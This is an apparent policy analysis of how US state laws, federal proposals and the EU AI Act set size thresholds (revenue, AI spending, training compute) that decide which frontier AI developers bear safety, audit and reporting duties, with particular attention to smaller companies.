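New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The new text follows California's law so closely that it copies whole definitions, according to Cooley. It replaces the $100 million cost condition for frontier models, the rule on distilled models and the test of total compute spending with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Legislators also dropped the annual audits, the whistleblower section and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

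Changing the measure from compute spending to revenue changed which companies counted as large. Suppose Company C has raised $2 billion from investors, spent $600 million on compute for frontier models and had $50 million in revenue last year. Company D is an established software firm with $800 million in revenue that trained one frontier model for $94 million. Under the first RAISE Act, Company C had the full duties, and Company D had none because its model cost less than $100 million. Under the amended act, Company D has the full duties and Company C has only the basic ones, even though Company C has spent much more on frontier models.

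The amendment reduced the duties of some small developers and added to those of others. A startup that distils another company's frontier model now has no duties unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The first act did not cover a startup that trained a model above that level for less than $100 million, but such a startup must now give New York a basic report with each new model and report any critical safety incident.

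New York's law differs from California's in three ways that particularly affect smaller developers. The first is that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York's deadline is tight for a company with no incident team, although missing it carries no fine in the lower tier.

New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, including extra reporting or publication requirements. That power is not limited to large developers, so regulators could add to a smaller developer's duties. California state agencies have no comparable power, so a smaller developer there can expect its duties to stay the same until legislators pass another law.

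The last difference is that New York exempts academic research. Cooley notes that California has no such exemption. Read literally, SB 53 would put a Californian university in the upper tier if it trained a frontier model and had yearly revenue above $500 million, as large research universities can.

### Illinois adds an annual audit

SB 315 in Illinois uses the same two tiers and adds a duty that neither of the other states imposes. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes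 under the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

A developer that becomes large after 2028 gets 90 days before the audit duty begins. If its revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, it becomes large on 1 January 2029 and must start engaging auditors on 1 April. California's statute has no such grace period, so a company that passes $500 million in November has until 1 January to write, publish and start following a framework, possibly before it has final revenue figures for the year.

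Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable auditors at first, because accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would have to compete with the leading laboratories for auditors.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which again apply to large frontier developers. It also reports that New York's law still has a $100 million compute-cost condition, but the March amendment had repealed that condition.

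The next table compares the three laws where they differ.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports, both tiers | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules that reach smaller frontier developers | Yes | None in this law | Yes |
| Outside audit of large frontier developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration of large frontier developers, with fees | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
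| Maximum penalty, large frontier developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Smaller frontier developers do not have to register or pay the fees that New York and Illinois divide among large developers to fund the administration of their laws. If only five companies qualified as large, those five would cover the whole cost.

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate across the country. As a result, a growing company loses its exemption in all three states on the same January 1. Latham & Watkins therefore advises companies below the thresholds to monitor their growth and start building compliance systems well in advance. A company with $400 million in revenue that follows this advice pays for some of the upper tier's duties while still exempt from them.

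### What revenue measures

Revenue is easier to establish than the market price of a training run, which SB 1047 relied on. Companies already keep sales accounts, and a state lawyer can ask to see them.

None of the three states' definitions of a large frontier developer specifies how to calculate gross revenue, which leaves some room for argument. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's model through a cloud company's platform, and the cloud company keeps $150 million. Depending on the contract, accounting rules may have the developer record the full $600 million or only the $450 million it receives, which would put it below the $500 million threshold.

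Because income from outside AI counts, the upper tier could include companies from any industry. *More on SB 53* cites the NAICS Association, a business-data company, which counted around 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024. They include banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. Any of them that trained a frontier model would be in the upper tier. A bank with a ten-person AI team would then need the same framework as a leading laboratory, while a specialist laboratory with $400 million in revenue, all from AI, would not.

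This is unlikely to affect many companies. The same essay predicts that nearly all of them would license and customise a model, because training one is so expensive and difficult, and a company that only customises a model stays outside both tiers. The essay warns that SB 53 slightly discourages large companies from building their own models. But the cost of writing a safety framework is probably minor compared with the cost of a training run above 10^26 operations.

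A more serious problem is that revenue excludes money from investors. SB 53's instructions for the yearly review of its definitions describe the companies meant for the upper tier as "well-resourced frontier developers". AI laboratories often train their largest models with invested money, before they have many customers. A laboratory with $5 billion in the bank and no sales is well-resourced in the ordinary sense, but it falls in the lower tier. So does a rich laboratory that gives its models away.

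Timing adds to the problem. Suppose Company B has $50 million in revenue in 2026, releases a popular frontier model in February 2027 and takes in $4 billion by December. It stays in the lower tier throughout 2027. On 1 January 2028 it must have a framework that covers all its frontier models, including the February one. But a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If Company B never releases a substantially modified version of the February model, it never has to publish a risk summary for it, however many people use it.

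The lag can also keep a company in the upper tier too long. A developer whose sales collapse in 2027 keeps the full duties through the end of that year. In 2028 it moves down a tier, even if it has just trained its most capable model.

Unlike SB 1047's dollar figures, the $500 million threshold doesn't rise with inflation. If prices grew by 3% a year, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $372 million in today's money, so the upper tier would gradually take in smaller companies.

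### The legislature's finding about smaller companies

California's legislators acknowledged the weakness of a size test by including in the law a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The finding covers all general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whose developers may have no duties.

The finding's words "in the future" are hard to reconcile with the lower tier's duties. SB 53 already requires a startup with a frontier model to report catastrophic harm and to be truthful about catastrophic risk, and those duties would be pointless if legislators thought only large companies' models could cause such harm. The finding makes more sense as an explanation of why the lower tier's duties are so light.

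Under the July version of the bill, if the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources or well behind the frontier might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to report this promptly to the legislature, with a proposal. Regulating those developers would still have required a new law. The September amendments replaced this role with a yearly review by the Department of Technology, whose task on the revenue threshold is to keep the definition aimed at well-resourced companies.

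*More on SB 53* treats the finding as an admission that the carve-out is provisional, and advises companies that rely on it to plan for its being narrowed or removed. The essay holds that SB 53 is not worth the burden for companies of any size, so it is not calling for startups to be regulated.

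## Measuring size by spending on AI development

A developer can spend billions of dollars on chips, researchers and data before it sells anything, so it may count as small under a revenue test in the year it trains its most powerful model. Some drafters prefer to measure spending on AI instead. A developer can also predict its spending better than its sales, because it sets its own research budget.

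Spending on AI development is harder to check than revenue. Revenue is a single line in a company's accounts, but few companies report AI research separately from their other engineering, and the same chips may train a new model one week and serve customers the next. Someone has to decide how much of these shared costs to count as AI development, and a company near the threshold has a reason to choose a split that keeps it below.

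### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest argument for a spending test. It proposes that the law apply to companies based on how much they spend on AI, regardless of what their individual models are like.

A law that applies directly to dangerous models is difficult to write. Researchers still disagree about which properties make a model dangerous and how to measure them. Those properties would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. A company would also have a reason not to look for them if finding one brought it under the law. The law therefore needs a proxy for danger, such as a developer's spending on AI.

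They argue that training compute is a weak proxy and is getting weaker. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It beat other frontier models at mathematics and coding. In many comparisons, so did o1-mini, a much smaller version whose training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this kind also do better when they get more computing time per question, which a threshold on training compute does not measure.

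Compute is hard to count, too. A legislature has to decide whether to include training that continues after release, and what to do when a developer uses a regulated model to find a design that needs less compute, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. If states decide differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another. The state laws that followed the paper resolve part of this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they don't count the compute a model uses when it answers.

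Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules about individual models would miss some of the worst risks, because those risks aren't tied to any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and use it to build its own models. A new employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might combine a capable model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker one that has it, creating a risk that neither poses alone.

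Companies also change more slowly than models. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug stays the same after it ships, but it regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. They expect legislators to find it easier to track a few companies' budgets than the latest training methods, and so to revise the threshold less often.

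Finally, a high spending threshold exempts startups and lets regulators, who have few technical staff, concentrate on the leading companies. The paper counts only five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025.

"Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance" suggests a sample trigger that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending closes a gap in the state laws, which consider only the previous year's revenue. A laboratory that raises $5 billion in January and budgets $2 billion for that year's research would be covered immediately. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and the paper also describes a mixed test, such as one model above 10^26 operations plus a certain level of spending, as a sensible intermediate step. Later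 federal proposals have all used mixed tests.

One objection is that a company could split its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. They take more seriously the objection that the rule would cover too few developers. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, developers well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that, and maintain only that a law for the biggest developers would still be necessary.

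The risks of leaked secrets and insider sabotage are a good reason to put duties on a developer's whole operation, but not to limit those duties to big spenders, because a laboratory with a modest budget can face the same risks. Singling out big spenders makes sense only if the most dangerous work happens where the most money is spent. That was a reasonable belief about the handful of frontier companies in 2025, but it is the part of the argument that better algorithms are most likely to weaken, since they could let developers do equally dangerous work with less money.

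Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on all their models, so that nobody has to decide when a modified model counts as new. Periodic reports would also cover models a company released before it became large, which SB 53's risk summaries can miss. A law could require them whatever trigger it uses.

### Anthropic's two proposals

On the day the Carnegie paper appeared, Anthropic suggested exempting smaller developers in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million and research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. The wording does not make clear whether the two formed a single test or were alternatives for legislators to choose between. California's drafters adopted the revenue measure but not the spending one.

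The company's next proposal was much more definite. Anthropic (2026), its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The revenue threshold would rise with inflation. Because only AI revenue counts, a supermarket chain that trained a large model could no longer reach it through grocery sales. Capital spending no longer counts either, so a company that spends $1 billion on data centres but little on research would not meet the spending condition.

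The spending condition in Anthropic's full framework is annual, though the framework doesn't specify whether the year is the last calendar year, the current one or any twelve months. Anthropic's summary page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, leaves out "per year" and gives only "more than $1 billion on AI R&D". That wording could be read as total spending over a company's life, which might cover many more developers.

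Covered developers would publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months and a system card for each significantly more capable model. They would also hire an independent evaluator, run a security programme and certify every year that they had followed their own safety framework. There is no lower tier of duties, so a developer below both financial thresholds would have none, even if it trained a model with 10^27 operations.

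### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has two financial conditions that must both be met. It is still a bill as of December 2026. It defines a frontier developer much as the state laws do, by training compute above 10^26 operations, and sorts these developers into three tiers. A developer in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it.

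| Tier | Test over the preceding 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No financial test | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
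| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation for continuing assessment |

An auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, which could be a weak one. A verification organisation judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, using the bill's standard that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, this organisation can see unredacted records at any time. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

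The bottom tier would face heavier obligations than its counterpart in the states. According to Trahan's summary, every frontier developer would have to publish a report that includes capabilities and risk assessments, whereas California requires only large developers to summarise their risk assessments. Unauthorised access to a model's weights would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. The summary also gives a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day without limiting it to the upper tiers. The Secretary could suspend a frontier developer's model in an emergency, whatever the company's size. In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

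The bill counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats it for accounting or tax. If a developer buys $900 million of chips for training, the whole sum counts when it incurs the cost, even if its accounts spread the cost over several years. The bill does not list the cost of running a finished model for customers. It does count safety testing, which Casper and colleagues advise against.

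The spending does not have to be on frontier models or even general-purpose ones. A carmaker that spent $1 billion over three years on self-driving software and then trained one frontier model would be a large frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is narrower because it counts only work on broadly capable models.

The test looks back over 36 months and applies afresh on the first day of each month, so it responds to growth sooner than SB 53's calendar-year rule. Company B, the startup from the discussion of SB 53, had $50 million in revenue in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027, and it stayed in California's lower tier until January 2028. If it had also spent $1 billion on AI development by the end of 2026, it would become large under the FRONTIER Act on 1 February 2027, because its January sales would take its revenue past $50 million. It would then have 90 days to publish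 a framework, assuming that the act was already more than a year old. The 36-month window also slows a company's exit. A developer that spends $1.2 billion evenly over 2027 and then stops would still meet the spending condition in March 2030.

The revenue condition partly defeats the purpose of measuring spending, because a laboratory with no sales can spend $20 billion and stay in the bottom tier. The drafters may have wanted to spare research groups without products, though Trahan's summary gives no reason. The revenue threshold is low, about $1.4 million a month, so most laboratories would exceed it soon after they began selling. Laboratories that give their models away or keep them for internal use would stay below it. Outsiders learn least about models used only internally, and the duty to report risks from internal use begins only at the large tier.

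The definition of an affiliate also has a gap. The bill adds the figures of any company that controls the developer "through an intermediary". Read literally, that covers a grandparent company but not a direct parent, so a laboratory that a conglomerate owns directly could argue that only its own figures count. A court might well reject that reading, but the drafters could close the gap by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

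The Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them.

Obernolte and Trahan had circulated a much longer discussion draft in June, the 269-page Great American AI Act. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay whose writer worked through the whole draft with the help of an AI model, rates it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far. The July bill has nine sections and covers only frontier AI safety.

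### Three firms under four tests

These rules can classify completely different developers as large. For example, three developers might each have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have no affiliates.

Firm A is a research laboratory with rich investors and few customers. Over the past 36 months it had $20 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI development, $1.5 billion of it last year. Firm B sells popular AI products that it developed on a small research budget. It has $600 million a year in AI revenue and spent $300 million on development over the 36 months. Firm C is a younger company that has begun selling products. Over the same period it had $60 million in revenue and spent $1.2 billion on development, $500 million of it last year.

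| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $20 million | $1.8 billion | $60 million |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $2 billion | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| AI development spending last year | $1.5 billion | At most $300 million | $500 million |
| SB 53, large tier | No | **Yes** | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | **Yes** | No | No |
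| Anthropic's June 2026 test | **Yes** | **Yes** | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | No | No | **Yes** |

SB 53's size test covers only Firm B, because it counts only the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's test covers a firm that meets either a spending or a revenue threshold, so it includes Firm A for its spending and Firm B for its revenue. It excludes Firm C, which spent only half of the required $1 billion last year, but would include it if the test added up three years of spending.

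The FRONTIER Act puts a developer in the large tier only if it meets thresholds for both revenue and spending on AI development. Firm A's revenue is too low and Firm B's spending is too low, so only Firm C qualifies, though it has neither the highest revenue nor the highest spending. One more contract worth $31 million would put Firm A in the large tier too.

The rules also differ in how they treat firms outside the top tier. Under the FRONTIER Act, Firms A and B would still have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report incidents, and the government could suspend their models in an emergency. Under Anthropic's framework, Firm C would have no duties. Ranking the rules only by the number of firms in their top tier would miss this difference.

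### The dispute over 10^25 operations

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had privately shown lawmakers a draft federal safety bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

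Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft bill as too weak. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it set no standards for evaluators, made it very hard to block a dangerous model and overrode state laws. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised revisions within days.

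David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the draft as too broad. In a post of 17 October, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He criticised the threshold again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that it was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations of the leading models, and that compliance costs would weigh most on smaller firms and independent developers.

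Whether he is right depends mainly on whether the draft keeps the framework's financial test. The best evidence is Anthropic's own description of the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", referring to the ideas in the June framework (quoted at length in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A company spokesperson also told Politico that the bill represents the framework's proposals. Both descriptions are general, and Cimino added that the draft leaves out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. But the test of who is covered is the foundation of the framework, so the draft probably keeps it.

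Without the size test, Sacks would be right, because 10^25 operations cost about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour, the price in the earlier calculations, and many startups can afford that. Under the test, a startup that spends $14 million on a model and has $30 million in sales has no obligations. The 10^25 threshold would matter to it only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. An independent developer would not come near either figure. Chen (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an analysis from the Chinese business site Huxiu, counts only five companies that meet the framework's test today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Even if Chen missed several, the framework would cover far less than most of Silicon Valley.

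Sacks did write "eventually", and the list would grow if annual research budgets of $1 billion became common. The framework's spending figure, unlike its revenue figure, is not adjusted for inflation. The framework also calls for a government agency to review the criteria every year, and the agency could in principle lower them. But a company that spends $1 billion a year on research is not small in any ordinary sense, whatever its age.

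His objection is stronger for successful companies that sell AI products and train fairly modest models of their own. Suppose one earns $600 million a year from a coding assistant and trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. None of the three state laws would cover it, because its model is below 10^26 operations. Anthropic's test would, and the company would need an outside evaluator and a risk report every six months for a model trained with about a thirtieth of the leaders' compute. A company that only fine-tunes another company's large model might also be covered, since it's unclear from the framework whether "develop" includes fine-tuning.

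Anthropic would presumably answer that what matters is how dangerous a model is. It based its thresholds on what it currently believes a potentially dangerous model takes to train, and it expects that amount to fall. Sacks's comparison with 10^27 operations shows that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 is well behind the frontier, but that model would still be dangerous if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

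The draft could leave startups at the frontier with fewer duties than they have now. Hashim reports that it would override the California, New York and Illinois laws, much as the FRONTIER Act would. If the draft has the framework's single tier, Firm C would lose its basic state duties and gain no federal ones. Cimino has said that Anthropic will rewrite the preemption language, but the changes he described concern evaluators and a laboratory's ability to shut down a model, not the duties of smaller developers.

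## How the EU AI Act treats small providers

The EU AI Act uses the threshold of 10^25 operations that Sacks considers too low, and it has no revenue or spending test. A startup that trains a model above that threshold has the same core duties as Google. Smaller companies get help with compliance, but nearly all of it applies to high-risk products such as hiring software, and very little to frontier models.

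The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI products. A high-risk AI system is a product for a sensitive use, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a lift. The company that develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market is its "provider", wherever the company is based.

### The presumption of systemic risk

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the basic duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the systemic-risk duties apply to them too.

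Under Article 51 of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators can establish this with benchmarks and other tests, but the law presumes it once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. A startup that has reserved enough chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations probably already knows that it will meet the condition, so it may have to notify the Commission before training starts.

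According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission. It can submit evidence that its model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no such risk. If the Commission rejects the evidence, the model keeps its classification.

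A developer behind the frontier can argue that its model doesn't meet the definition of high-impact capabilities, which requires at least matching the most advanced models. If the leading models took about 10^27 operations to train, as Sacks says, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 took a fiftieth of that. If it also scores far below the leaders on benchmarks, it is hard to maintain that it matches them. The argument doesn't depend on the developer's size, so a large company with an equally weak model could make it too. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission should accept few such arguments, so a startup can't count on winning.

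The Commission can also designate a model that took fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's tested capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to a question-and-answer page from the European Commission. Revenue, staff and funding are not among those examples, so a ten-person company whose model became popular enough could have the full duties. None of the three American state laws gives an agency this power over a single model below the compute threshold. (The Commission can change the threshold itself too, as the European Commission (2025) explains.)

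Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Progress by other developers might count as a new reason, since a model that was among the most advanced in January may be well behind by December.

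### Who counts as small

The EU uses its general definitions of company size, which it wrote for ordinary businesses. An SME has fewer than 250 staff, and either turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A small mid-cap exceeds those limits but has fewer than 750 staff, and either turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million.

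A company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. A laboratory with 100 staff, €20 million in turnover and €2 billion of investors' money in the bank is therefore an SME. California similarly puts a rich laboratory without sales in its lower tier. The EU is stricter about shareholders. Its rules count part of the figures of any company that owns 25% or more of the firm, with exceptions for some investors such as venture capital funds. The American state laws add a shareholder's revenue only if the shareholder controls the developer.

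### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Act's relief for small firms originally stopped at the SME limits. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, extended part of that relief to small mid-caps. According to its recitals, these companies grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but face similar administrative burdens, and the law should make it easier for an SME to grow into one. The extension directly addresses the abrupt loss of relief at 250 staff, though a smaller loss remains at 750.

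The table shows the main forms of relief after the amendments.

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps | Applies to general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | Yes | Yes, new in 2026 | No, only high-risk systems |
| Simplified parts of the quality management system | Yes, if independent; before 2026, only firms with fewer than 10 staff | No | No, only high-risk systems |
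| Reduced fees for conformity assessment | Yes | No | No, only high-risk systems |
| Priority in national regulatory sandboxes | Yes | No | No, only AI systems |
| Priority in a planned EU-level sandbox | Yes, new in 2026 | Yes, new in 2026 | No, but open to products built on the provider's own model |
| Lower cap on fines | Yes | Yes, new in 2026, except for banned practices | No |
| Lighter terms in the Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, since 2025 | Yes |

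The Commission must create a simplified form that small providers can use in place of the long list of documents the Act requires for a high-risk system. Notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify high-risk products, must accept the form. Providers of general-purpose models have a separate documentation duty, and the Act offers no simplified form for it.

A quality management system is the set of written procedures a provider uses to keep its high-risk products within the law. The Omnibus added SMEs and small mid-caps by name to the rule that this system should be in proportion to the provider's size, but little has changed because the rule already covered providers of every size. The Omnibus also made a more useful change, which lets SMEs satisfy some elements of the system in a simplified way. This option excludes small mid-caps and any SME with a "partner" or "linked" enterprise,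 such as a corporate shareholder with a 25% stake.

INNOQ's *Article 62* lists support measures for SMEs, including guidance, lower fees for conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk product meets the rules) and priority in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes where companies can test products with a regulator's help. The Omnibus did not extend these measures to small mid-caps, but it did let the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, set up a new EU-level sandbox and give both SMEs and small mid-caps priority there. This sandbox comes closest to helping a small frontier developer because it is open to companies that build products on their own models, though they would be testing the product rather than the model.

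The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Most of the Act's help for small firms therefore concerns duties that have not yet taken effect. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

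### The cap on fines

The Act normally caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, the cap is whichever is lower. The text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces limits this rule to fines "referred to in this Article", which is Article 99. Fines on providers of general-purpose models are in Article 101.

The European Commission's *Article 101*, which includes the Omnibus amendments, has no rule for small firms. It lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lower cap for small firms is in Article 99, as is the new cap for small mid-caps, so neither protects a small provider of such a model.

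An SME with €20 million in turnover faces a maximum fine of €600,000, or 3% of its turnover, if it breaks the rules for high-risk systems. If it breaks the rules for general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million, or three quarters of its turnover. Under the general-purpose rules, 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, so every SME below that level faces the same €15 million maximum. Companies above it never risk more than 3%, so the smallest providers face the highest maximum fine relative to their sales.

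If the same startup sells a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. The Omnibus applies the limits in Article 99 to fines for breaches involving the chatbot, so the startup could pay at most €600,000 for most of those breaches, but up to €15 million for a breach involving the model.

The Commission is unlikely to demand the maximum fine from a startup. It must consider proportionality, the gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can also reduce the fine. The amount is still left to the Commission's judgment, whereas an SME with a high-risk product has a firm limit on its fine.

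Even under Article 99, small mid-caps get less protection than SMEs, because their lower cap on fines doesn't cover banned practices, such as manipulative AI. A small mid-cap with €150 million in turnover could be fined up to €35 million for a banned practice, whereas an SME's cap would limit the fine to 7% of turnover, or €10.5 million.

### The Code of Practice

The only relief that applies directly to frontier models is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the commitments for models with systemic risk. Providers can voluntarily sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code treated small mid-caps like SMEs a year before the Omnibus.

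A signatory must write a safety framework, test the model for specified dangers such as help with biological weapons, and release it only if the risks are acceptable. It must send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies this decision. Signatories that are SMEs or small mid-caps have the following easier terms:

- They may put less detail in the Model Report, as far as their size and capacity make that necessary.
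- They may ask the AI Office for help with the duties to arrange outside testing and to give independent researchers free access to the model. The AI Office may provide support or resources, but it doesn't have to.
- They may give one board member the main responsibility for overseeing risk, where a larger company would assign it to a committee or another independent body.
- They need only one executive to monitor risk management. In a larger company, that executive must not also run research or product development. The text for small firms doesn't repeat this ban, and it would add almost nothing if the ban still applied.
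- Their board can check the company's risk management from time to time, without the internal audit function that larger signatories need.

The Code's introduction suggests that SMEs and small mid-caps may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but none of the commitments contains such an exemption. A small signatory can write a shorter Model Report, but it must still write one and meet the same incident-reporting deadlines as larger ones.

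Two other provisions may matter more to challengers, though they apply to companies of any size. The first lets signatories skip the Code's whole commitment on security if their model is less capable than a model that anyone can download. A startup well behind the best open models could therefore avoid some expensive work, such as encrypting its model's weights and securing the systems that store them. This exemption makes sense on safety grounds, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free.

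The other provision helps established developers more. A signatory can skip outside testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that was on the market before the Code or has already been through the full process. The signatory must know the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards well, a condition the Code treats as met for the signatory's own models. A leading laboratory that releases a smaller version of its flagship can use the flagship as the reference. A startup releasing its first model has no earlier model of its own to use, and competitors are unlikely to share enough information about theirs.

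A startup that doesn't sign the Code still has the Act's duties. It must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission asks it to report how it intends to do so. It would have to persuade the AI Office that its lighter arrangements are adequate, because the Code's easier terms apply only to signatories.

### What small companies asked for

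ACT, an association of small technology companies, lobbied for the Omnibus, arguing that the duties for high-risk systems were disproportionate for small firms. ACT (2026) welcomed the extension to small mid-caps because many of its members will outgrow the SME definition "long before they have the compliance infrastructure of a large platform." That is a reasonable argument for helping a company with 300 staff, since a firm doesn't gain a legal department simply by reaching 250 employees.

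ACT also wanted practical tools such as templates, but the Omnibus mostly changed the legal text. ACT objected that postponing a duty doesn't make it cheaper to meet, and that there may be too few bodies to certify all the high-risk products by the new deadlines. The EU-level sandbox will be useful only if small teams can meet its entry requirements, which the Commission has yet to specify.

ACT's complaint about frontier models is that the rules for general-purpose models got "no parallel relief". In its response to a consultation on the draft Code, ACT (2024) had already asked for proportionality measures designed for SMEs and for templates for documentation, risk assessment and transparency. The Code's transparency chapter includes a European Commission form for documenting a model, which any provider can use. The safety chapter has easier terms for small firms but no template for a framework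 or a Model Report, the two longest documents that a frontier model provider has to write.

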